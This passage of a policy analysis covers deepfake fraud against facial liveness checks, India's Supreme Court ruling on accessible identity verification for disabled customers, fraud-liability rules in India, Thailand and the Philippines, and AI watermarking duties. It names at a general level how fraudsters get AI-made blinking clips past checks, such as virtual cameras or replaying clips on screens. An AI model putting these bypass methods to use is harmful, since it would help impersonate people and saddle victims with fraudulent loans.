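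A Ugandan whose ID card understates his age by nine years has to rely on broad rights to health, equality and social security, and a government can answer that it is still correcting its records. Disabled Indians have a more specific right under their country's 2016 disability law to "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that let them exercise their rights equally with others and do not impose an undue burden. The most important judgment so far on face checks was based on that law.

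### The customer who could not blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. Staff told her she had to blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible. After she complained on social media, a bank executive offered to make an exception for her, but she wanted the rule changed for everyone, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*.

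She faced the same demand when she tried to buy a SIM card, and eventually bought one in her husband's name. Phone companies check customers' identities to know who uses each number, but in her case the check led to a false record, the kind Indonesia is now trying to prevent with face scans.

Prasun and other acid attack survivors petitioned the Supreme Court in 2024. The court joined their case with that of Amar Jain, a blind lawyer who had difficulty with more than blinking. Apps gave no spoken help with pointing the camera at his face or finding the front of a document. He had to type a code within 30 seconds or read one off the screen. Providers accepted a picture of a signature but not of a thumbprint, which many blind people use to sign. He also risked rejection if a friend guided him, because the Reserve Bank tells banks to reject any applicant who is prompted during a video check.

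None of the regulators defended requiring customers to blink. The Reserve Bank replied that it had never required blinking, and that a bank official on a video call could ask varied questions instead. The telecoms department and the pensions regulator gave similar answers. The securities regulator said that liveness checks guard against spoofing, but that firms could also use nodding, facial expressions or a code held up to the camera.

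The rules required a live photograph without defining "live". Banks and their software suppliers had settled on blinking as the test, and staff then treated it as a legal requirement. Prasun was in a branch, where a bank employee could see that she was alive. But a check that staff cannot bypass has some value against dishonest employees, such as the operators accused in Ahmedabad.

### The judgment

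On 30 April 2025 Justices J.B. Pardiwala and R. Mahadevan ruled for the petitioners. They accepted that identity checks are needed to prevent fraud and money laundering. But the disability law bans discrimination and requires reasonable accommodation, and the court had recently ruled that violating the rights in that law also violates the constitution. The justices therefore held that the petitioners were entitled to an identity check they could complete.

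The judges went further and held that digital access is part of the right to life and liberty under Article 21 of the constitution, which Indian courts have long read to include a life with dignity. They reasoned that people now need digital services to bank, study, get medical care and claim benefits. They called closing the digital divide a "constitutional imperative", and said the state must serve groups including villagers, older people, the poor and linguistic minorities.

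The court's 20 directions are narrower than its reasoning, and most concern disabled people. In *Access Denied?*, Simte (2025) points out that the judgment does not directly address labourers with worn fingerprints or old people whose irises no longer scan. He thinks it gives them grounds for a future case, which seems right, though they would have to argue from the general right to digital access.

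The court told the Reserve Bank to have banks adopt alternatives to blinking and to clarify that video checks do not require it. Regulators must let customers submit a picture of a thumbprint, and the telecoms department must keep paper-based checks available. Every regulated firm must undergo accessibility audits and include blind people when it tests a new app. Disabled customers must get a helpline, a way to complain, and a named human officer who can overrule an automated rejection.

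That last direction could help many people without disabilities, but the court limited it to cases where an accessibility problem caused the failure.

The judgment also leaves open whether preventing fraud could justify a liveness check that some disabled people cannot complete. The disability law permits a discriminatory rule if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", and a bank could argue that requiring a particular gesture is the only way to stop widespread deepfake fraud. The judges did not have to weigh that argument because every regulator denied requiring customers to blink.

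### What regulators did next

On 23 May 2025, the securities regulator told the firms it regulates to comply with the judgment, according to TaxGuru. The Reserve Bank issued two documents on 14 August. One was a circular, reprinted by TaxGuru. Its only instruction was that banks, lenders and payment companies take "appropriate measures" to follow the judgment, "as applicable".

The other amended the rules themselves. Reserve Bank of India (2025) added disabled people to the groups that a bank's customer policy must not exclude. It barred banks from rejecting an application "without application of mind", an Indian legal phrase for not actually considering the case, and required the official who rejects one to record the reasons. It also prohibited liveness checks that exclude people with special needs, and expressly allowed banks to use Aadhaar's face check.

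The *Master Directions* now go further and state that blinking, smiling, frowning and similar gestures are not mandatory. They still require spoof-detection software, so a bank may not simply switch off the test for a customer who cannot blink.

| What the court ordered | What followed |
|---|---|
| Alternatives to blinking | Reserve Bank rules make no facial gesture mandatory |
| A human officer who can overrule automated rejections | An officer must consider each rejection and record the reasons; the clause does not mention overruling the software |
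| Customers can reuse a completed identity check elsewhere | Banks may rely on records in the central KYC registry without verifying identity again |
| Firms follow official accessibility standards | Government had still not finalised the mandatory rules in July 2026 |

In a separate case in November 2024, the Supreme Court ordered the government to write binding accessibility rules under the disability law, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026). Twenty months later, the judges were still telling officials to give experts' suggestions "threadbare" consideration before finishing the rules, according to Mohanty's *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts* (2026). The law gives service providers two years to comply once such rules take effect, so even rules issued in early 2027 might not bind every bank until 2029.

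In August 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a plea from a disabled candidate for the national medical entrance examination who wanted another way to prove their identity (Bakshi, 2026, *NEET-UG : Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking Alternative Verification Methods*).

Jain also went back to court, arguing that many blind people still could not complete Aadhaar's face check without help more than 18 months after the judgment. On 16 November 2026 the court threatened the government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings unless they produced a detailed response and a fixed timetable (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*). The court noted that people need the check for pensions, rations and banking.

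The rules changed quickly, but the most widely used face check in India did not change enough. The Reserve Bank could check on banks without waiting for another petition. Banks must now record why they reject each applicant, so it could ask how many people failed the liveness check and how many of them later got an account another way.

### Accessibility and security in the blink test

The two Indian cases both show that blinking is a poor test of whether a person is present, because some people can't blink and a video can imitate it. Prasun's case suggests that the check was too strict, while the Ahmedabad allegation that an AI-made blinking clip passed an official check suggests that it was too lax.

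A test is useful to a bank only if genuine customers pass it much more often than fakes do. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of genuine customers pass a blink test and 1 percent of printed photographs do. A genuine customer is then 99 times as likely to pass, which is why blink tests made sense when the usual fake was a photograph. If 90 percent of prepared blinking videos pass, a genuine customer is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a video (0.99 ÷ 0.90), and the bank learns almost nothing from a pass.

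This is also why banks can't drop the test without replacing it, since a printed photograph would then work again. A random head turn should stop a prepared clip, and Prasun could presumably do one. But a live face swap can copy both a head turn and the answers to a bank official's questions. The more promising defences against that attack examine the camera and the phone, so they do not depend on what a customer's face can do.

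Many of Jain's requests would not weaken security. Spoken directions such as "move the phone left" would not help a thief, nor would a spoken description of which side of the card is showing or, within reason, a longer time limit for typing a code.

Other accommodations do carry a risk, most clearly letting someone prompt the applicant. Gangs hire people to pass face checks and may stand beside them giving instructions, so an official who hears a second voice has good reason to worry. But the voice could also be a wife helping her blind husband with the camera. Jain asked the court to change the rule against prompting, but none of the court's 20 directions mentions it, and the Reserve Bank has kept it. The Reserve Bank does let a bank's agent sit with the customer during a video check if the bank records who the agent was, which is a workable compromise where agents are honest and nearby.

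One-time codes are another problem, although people who can't use a camera can often use a code. The court asked the Reserve Bank to make more use of codes when customer and official meet face to face, which would force a thief to turn up in person. Banks may also open accounts remotely with only an Aadhaar code, but the balance is capped at 100,000 rupees and loans at 60,000 rupees a year, and a fuller identity check is required within a year. The bank must send codes and alerts only to the mobile number registered with Aadhaar.

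The Ahmedabad gang allegedly replaced that number, and its usual loans would have been under the limit, so the precaution would have sent every warning to the thief.

Reusing identity checks involves a third trade-off. The court wanted the central KYC registry to spare people, such as blind customers who struggle with these checks, from repeating them at every bank. Under an amendment described in Saraf and Partners' *RBI issues amendment Directions on Know Your Customer (KYC) norms* (2026), a bank that relies on current, compliant registry records need not verify the customer's identity again. But if a deepfake fooled the first bank, the second may not check the customer's face at all. The Reserve Bank already bars banks from opening accounts using registry records that came from a remote code check. It could also require a new identity check before a large loan.

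Exemptions based on a declared disability need similar care. Nigerian examination cheats falsely declared albinism, and JAMB's registrar thought they wanted officials to look less closely at their blended photographs. The Indian court told regulators to have customers' disabilities recorded so that firms could serve them properly. If a recorded disability also led to a weaker check, fraudsters would soon claim a disability. The alternative should therefore be a different test of similar strength, such as a visit from a bank official, and open to anybody who asks.

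Newer software that analyses face images passively requires no gestures, but it may still reject people like Prasun. Software that learned mostly from unscarred faces might flag a scarred or grafted face as suspicious, and FIDO's certification rules do not require separate results for people with facial disfigurements. A bank could replace the blink with passive analysis, comply with the wording of the Reserve Bank's rules, and still turn Prasun away. She would also find it harder to explain to a court why the software had rejected her.

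### What courts have not decided about deepfakes

Deepfakes were not the deciding issue in any of these judgments. The Indian Supreme Court's closest case is its continuing one on "digital arrest", a scam in which callers pose as police officers and keep victims on a video call until they pay. Indians filed 21,928 complaints about it in the first eight months of 2026, involving more than 6.47 billion rupees, or about 295,000 rupees each. According to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026), on 29 October the judges raised the question of making banks liable for such losses and asked to see the Reserve Bank's revised KYC rules, expected by 30 November, before they were issued.

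A ruling there would not settle cases like the Ahmedabad businessman's. Digital arrest victims send the money themselves, so the argument is about whether the bank should have stopped a genuine customer, whereas the businessman says he took no part in the transaction. A court would have to decide whether he owes a loan that a lender approved on the basis of a video of his face, and whether UIDAI bears any responsibility for a change to his record that its own equipment accepted.

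It would also need a standard of care. Vietnam's rules include numerical standards and a certificate requirement, so a judge there could at least ask whether a bank met them. India's Reserve Bank requires face software to have a "high degree of accuracy" and regular updates after any detected forgery, but sets no accuracy figure. A lender could claim that it used a reputable product, and a victim could reply that a clip made from a profile picture should not have fooled the software. Without published missed-attack rates, a judge would have little evidence for deciding between them.

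Victims may also struggle to prove that someone else passed a face check in their name. A bank that opens an account by video call must keep the recording, which an expert could examine for signs of a face swap. An organisation that uses Aadhaar's face check must not keep the biometric data, so a victim who denies being the person checked may face a log entry that records only a successful match. If judges treat the entry as strong evidence, the victim has almost no way to rebut it. Judges could instead require the organisation to show that the check was sound, because only the organisation and UIDAI hold the technical records.

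Banks' defences against fraud may also be challenged in court. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns* that the Delhi High Court, in a matter about bank customers and Aadhaar, observed that the growing use of AI and facial recognition to collect biometric data raises serious privacy concerns. Banks catch organised fraud partly by comparing faces and phones across many applications, which is hard to do without also profiling honest customers. If the Supreme Court makes banks pay for more fraud losses, they will want to make more of these comparisons, and the two courts may then need to agree on how much facial data banks may keep.

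## Who pays for fraud, and what AI companies must do

If a lender gives a 25,000-rupee loan to an impostor using a fake face, it loses the money unless it can collect from somebody else. It could pursue the person whose face the impostor used, or argue that a phone company or the state made the fraud possible. India, Thailand and the Philippines have all written new rules since 2024 on who bears fraud losses, but these rules deal mainly with money stolen from existing accounts and are poorly suited to loans taken out in someone else's name.

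### The loan in India

The Ahmedabad gang allegedly used a blinking video to change a businessman's Aadhaar-linked phone number. Police say it borrowed through the lending platforms RKBansal, True Credits and EarlySalary, according to Madhyamam's *Four arrested in Gujarat for using AI deepfakes*. After such a fraud, the lender has a contract in the victim's name and a record of a successful identity check. To recover the money in court, it would ordinarily have to prove that he agreed to the loan. But it can pressure him without suing by reporting the unpaid debt to a credit bureau.

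The victim then has to tell the lender, dispute the entry with the bureau and usually file a police complaint, and the correction can take weeks, according to Outlook Money's *When a loan shows up in your name*. The bureau cannot change the entry without the lender's written consent, the Indian magazine Moneylife reports, so the lender that accepted the fake face is the first to decide whether the victim owes the money.

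The central bank's new liability rules are unlikely to help him. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover seven kinds of bank (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’*, 2026), but many Indian loan apps work with lenders that are not banks. The rules also apply only to electronic transfers of funds, as stated in the version for payments banks (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). They protect customers when a thief takes money from their accounts, but don't seem to cover debt that a thief takes on in their name.

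If the gang had emptied an existing bank account instead, the bank would have to prove that the customer was careless. If it could not, it would owe the customer a full refund for any loss caused by its own failure. It would also owe a full refund if the failure lay elsewhere in the system, such as with a phone company, and the customer reported the fraud within five calendar days. A false entry in the Aadhaar register could plausibly count as such a failure, in which case the bank would pay for UIDAI's mistake.

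The five days start at the transaction, even if the customer finds out later. A thief who has changed the phone number registered with the bank receives the alerts, so the victim may miss the deadline. The rules require banks to verify customers' numbers periodically, but they also list failing to tell the bank about a new number as carelessness, which could count against people whose SIM cards have lapsed.

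Careless customers bear their own losses until they report the fraud, but for one year they can claim compensation, once in a lifetime, on losses of up to 50,000 rupees. They receive 85 percent of the loss or 25,000 rupees, whichever is less. On a 40,000-rupee loss, the customer receives 25,000 rupees. The Reserve Bank contributes 19,118 of this, and the customer's bank and the bank that received the stolen money pay 2,941 each. The Reserve Bank eventually wants banks to pay a larger share, according to New Kerala (2026).

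The final rules for payments banks are narrower than the Reserve Bank's March 2026 draft for commercial banks. The draft covered customers tricked into sending money to a scammer posing as a legitimate recipient, which would include many victims of deepfake investment adverts. The final rules cover stolen credentials and payments made under coercion. The draft would also have required a bank that rejects a claim to give the customer its logs of codes and messages. The final rules require only "supporting details, if any".

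### How Indian courts have treated disputed payments

Indian courts have ordered some large refunds under the older rules, which also placed the burden of proof on banks. In 2026 the Bombay High Court told HDFC Bank to repay about 3.8 million rupees that a customer lost after a thief took over his phone number. The court held that a bank can't refuse a refund just by showing that its system generated a one-time code, according to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026). In 2025 the Rajasthan High Court upheld an order requiring IDBI Bank to refund about 3.9 million rupees.

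The case closest to a fraudulent loan involved a credit card. In the Delhi High Court's *Sarwar Raza versus Ombudsman Reserve Bank of India & Anr* (2025), a lawyer said someone had changed his registered phone number at Citibank without his permission on 3 April 2022. The bank then issued a new card, and somebody used it to make a rent payment of 76,777 rupees. He complained on 12 April. The bank provisionally credited him, but in July it started billing him again because whoever made the payment had entered the right codes, which by then were going to the new number.

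He filed two complaints with the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, whose automated system closed both. It rejected one because an advocate had filed it, although the scheme allows advocates to file when they are the victim. The bank kept demanding payment after the court told it to stop, and a collection agent came to his home.

The bank eventually apologised and returned the money. In November 2025, more than three and a half years after the payment, the judge found that the way the number had changed was "still shrouded in mystery". She did not decide who was at fault, because that would have needed a fuller examination of the evidence. But she barred the bank from charging fees on the disputed sum, ordered it to pay 100,000 rupees in costs, and said the customer's credit score must be restored unless there were other grounds for lowering it. She also told the Reserve Bank to have legally trained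 people review the ombudsman's final rejections of complaints.

If the bank bears the burden of proof, an unexplained change of number should count in the customer's favour. This customer got his money back, but he was a lawyer who could argue his own case. Someone with a 25,000-rupee loan in their name would probably spend more on a lawyer than the loan is worth.

### The loan in Thailand

Thailand spreads the loss across more companies. Under a decree in force since April 2025, banks, payment companies, phone companies and social media platforms are jointly responsible for damage from technology crime, according to *Thailand Amends Emergency Decree on Technology Crime* (2025), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. A company is not liable if it proves that it met its regulator's standards.

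For a fraudulent loan, the lender would have to show that it ran the required identity checks. If the gang had used a stolen phone number, the phone company would have to show that it followed the telecoms regulator's rules. Courts decide how much each party was at fault, according to an article carried by Magzter. *Users share responsibility in financial fraud decree* (Banchongduang, 2025) reports that a deputy governor of the Bank of Thailand said negligent victims may have to bear the whole loss.

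Such a rule depends on clear standards. Tun-atiruj (2025) reported in *Platforms, banks in Thailand to share cybercrime liability under new decree* that, before the decree took effect, companies complained that it lacked clear thresholds and could leave them open to exploitation. The Bank of Thailand's fraud guidelines, which cover identity checks and money mule accounts, did not take effect until December 2025.

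Victims still had trouble recovering money at the start of 2026. Saree Ongsomwang, head of the Thailand Consumers Council, said they often had to sue and pay lawyers 10 to 20 percent of the sum involved, according to The Nation's *New cyber decree ‘not enough’ as fake apps spread* (2026). She also said that banks did not have to share losses when criminals used mule accounts, which seems to conflict with the decree's wording. Banks may be liable in principle but pay only after a victim wins in court.

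The council was helping in 111 cases where banks and credit card companies had sued consumers over debts from scams. These consumers are in much the same position as the victim of a fraudulent loan. The council campaigns for automatic compensation, and its figures do not show whether things were worse before the decree.

### The loan in the Philippines

The Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12010* (2024) comes closest to covering the impersonated person. It criminalizes opening an account with somebody else's identity, and it defines an account's owner to include the person "under whose name the account was opened". A bank with inadequate controls must return funds to the account owner, even if nobody has been convicted. But someone whose identity was used to take out a loan has no funds to get back until they start repaying it. They need the lender to cancel the debt, and the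 law doesn't clearly provide for that.

A bank is not liable if the central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, finds that its risk controls were adequate. But the same section makes banks liable if they fail to exercise "the highest degree of diligence". This leaves unclear whether a bank is liable when its controls meet the rules but a more careful bank would have caught the fake. The lawyer Amie Perez told reporters that a bank that met the required standard is not liable, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ).

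The article describes victims who did not get their money back. One family was still receiving demands for almost 250,000 pesos (about $4,000) after an elderly man entered a one-time code in response to a fake message. His bank treated the payments as valid because he had entered the code. These are a few people's accounts, and no central bank total for refunds is available for comparison.

The central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, also requires banks to pause a customer's transactions for 24 hours after a change of phone number, email address or device (*Circular No. 1213*, 2025). A bank with strong authentication may shorten the pause, but it is then fully accountable for the risk. This is a good rule because it makes banks answer for choosing convenience. Banks must also keep transaction logs for at least five years, including the device and the type of check the customer passed.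 These records would help a victim show that the device was not theirs.

The same circular tells banks to limit the use of texted codes and lists biometrics among the stronger methods for larger institutions. This should protect people like the elderly man, but thieves will gain more from a convincing fake face if more banks rely on face checks.

### What each rule encourages

| | India, from January 2027 | Thailand | Philippines |
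|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must show to avoid paying | The customer was careless | It met its regulator's standards | The central bank finds its controls adequate |
| Who pays for a theft if nobody was careless | Usually the bank | Probably the victim | Probably the victim |
| Does it cover a loan in a stranger's name? | Apparently not | Possibly, if a court agrees | Partly, but the remedy is a return of funds |

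The second row matters most for deepfakes, because a good one can pass a check that meets every standard. Thai and Philippine companies have a strong reason to meet the standards but less reason to exceed them. A bank that learns its certified software misses a new kind of fake might not replace the software until the regulator updates the rules.

Indian banks have more reason to improve their checks, but also more reason to blame customers. For a 40,000-rupee theft, a bank pays the full amount if it was at fault, but only 2,941 rupees under the temporary scheme if the customer was careless. The bank is the first to decide who was at fault, and it saves about 37,000 rupees by blaming the customer. An ombudsman that reviews complaints properly would limit this temptation.

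Making lenders pay for every impersonation would protect the people impersonated, but lenders would also turn away more genuine applicants. Suppose a lender earns 2,000 rupees on a good 25,000-rupee loan and loses the full 25,000 to an impostor. Lending is profitable as long as the chance that the applicant is an impostor is below about 7.4 percent (2,000 ÷ 27,000). If the lender can collect half of its losses from the people whose identities were stolen, that limit rises to 13.8 percent. If it instead bears the full loss and has to pay each victim 25,000 rupees in compensation, the limit falls to 3.8 percent.

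At that limit, the lender would refuse a group of applicants even though 96 percent of them are genuine. They are likely to have old or shared phones, or to have recently changed their number. A regulator could soften the effect by requiring lenders to offer these applicants an in-person check.

The Philippine law creates a similar problem with frozen payments. A bank that fails to hold disputed funds when required must compensate the victim, but one that holds them improperly faces only administrative action under that law, although it may still be liable under other laws. A bank in doubt will therefore tend to freeze the payment. Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1215* (2025) allows a bank to hold money for five days and then another 25, so a shopkeeper could wait a month for money from an honest sale.

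None of the three countries' rules makes the agency that runs the national register share the loss, even though it may be best placed to prevent the fraud. In the Ahmedabad case, UIDAI controlled the update kits and the check that the video allegedly passed. It could pay into a compensation fund for victims of false changes. If one phone number change in 10,000 were fraudulent and each fraudulent change cost the victim 50,000 rupees, the fund would need an average of 5 rupees per change. UIDAI would then save money by making the kits harder to misuse.

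### Labelling rules and AI laws

None of these rules requires AI companies to repay victims. Their duties come from separate rules, which mostly concern labeling synthetic media.

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic images, audio or video must label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another identifier. They must also take reasonable technical measures to prevent illegal output, including false documents and deceptive depictions of real people. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content.

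Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 with a transition period for systems already in use. It requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated media. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require identifiers in synthetic content, but at that point the bill still needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies.

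These rules suit media that people look at, such as a fake advert with a minister's face. A criminal attacking an identity check controls the video feed and can crop out a visible label. Metadata sits in the file, so it disappears when the criminal plays the clip on a screen in front of a camera or feeds the frames to the app through a virtual camera. An invisible watermark in the picture is harder to remove and may survive compression, but it only helps if the bank's software checks for it. The criminal can also use a tool that adds no watermark.

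Checking for watermarks could still be worthwhile because it would wrongly reject few people, whereas a liveness check can reject genuine customers who have a scar or a poor camera. A live picture from a phone's camera should not normally contain an AI generator's watermark, so finding one is strong evidence of a fake. Banks would need to make sure that phones' own photo-enhancement features don't trigger the check.

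Watermarks can also help investigators after a fraud. If a bank has kept the video, a watermark could show which company's tool made it, and police could ask that company for the account's records. Google already puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in images and video from its AI tools. If the Ahmedabad clip came from Gemini, as police allege, it may have contained this watermark, and an update kit that checked for it might have refused the clip.

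### Should general AI companies have to prevent this?

The police account is the best argument for putting duties on companies that make general AI assistants, because the gang allegedly used Gemini and Meta AI, which are easy to use and need no special hardware. If these assistants had refused to make a blinking video from a stranger's photograph, the gang would have needed another tool and perhaps more skill. The World Economic Forum lists effective watermarking and tighter access to AI models among the developments that could delay or limit the growth in attacks.

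Some criminals would respond to this duty by switching to open tools, which anyone can download and run without a company's supervision. World Economic Forum researchers found that open-source repositories and underground forums already distribute deepfake kits designed to beat identity checks. But not everyone would switch, because the desktop tools that swap faces in real time need a powerful graphics processor. If 70 of every 100 gangs switched, the duty would still stop the other 30, at least for a while.

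Refusing every suspicious request could also make investigations harder by pushing the more capable gangs to open models. A gang using a commercial assistant leaves account records with the provider and perhaps a watermark, while one running an open model on its own computer may leave neither.

AI companies also can't easily tell fraud from ordinary use. A request to make a face blink looks the same whether the user is animating a photograph of a grandparent or applying for a loan in someone else's name. Refusing all such requests would annoy many people and stop few criminals for long. A narrower duty makes more sense. Companies could refuse to animate a photograph cropped from an identity card, or to help when the user mentions getting past a bank's check. They could also keep records for a limited time so that police with a lawful request can trace a clip.

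India's rules already require reasonable measures against deceptive depictions of real people, which is a step towards such a duty. A regulator would have to spell out what is reasonable for an assistant that hasn't identified the person in an image. Tighter control of the Aadhaar update kits would have worked whichever tool the gang used, unlike a duty on AI companies.

### International frameworks

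The United Nations' 2024 Universal DPI Safeguards Framework covers digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared systems such as digital ID and instant payments. Its principles include avoiding harm and exclusion and giving people an effective remedy when something goes wrong. For Aadhaar, the remedy principle would support a right to have a fraudulent phone number change reversed and the resulting loans suspended during an investigation. The framework is voluntary, so victims can't sue to enforce that right unless national law also grants it.

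The World Economic Forum's 2026 recommendations are also voluntary, but more technical. They ask companies that sell identity checks to detect virtual cameras and to give a short reason for each rejection, such as a suspected virtual camera. They ask banks to run regular simulated attacks, maintain a way to appeal, and introduce new controls first where the risk is highest, including account opening and account recovery.

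Giving reasons for rejections would help people wrongly flagged for fraud, because bank staff could see what went wrong. It could also teach criminals what to fix, so a bank might show the detailed reason to its staff and tell the customer only how to try another way.

Another recommendation is to keep as little biometric data as possible, for as short a time as possible. To preserve evidence for victims, a bank could keep recordings of identity checks that led to a loan until the borrower has made several payments, and delete the others much sooner.

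The World Economic Forum also suggests laws that give people rights over their own face and voice, such as one Denmark has proposed. These rights would help someone get a platform to remove a fake video, but they would be hard to enforce against a gang that nobody has identified.

Contracts can make the recommendations binding. The World Economic Forum advises banks to make features such as virtual-camera detection a condition of purchase, and a government buying face-check software for its national register could do the same. The seller would then owe the buyer those features, but a person whose face a fraudster used to get a loan would not be a party to the contract.
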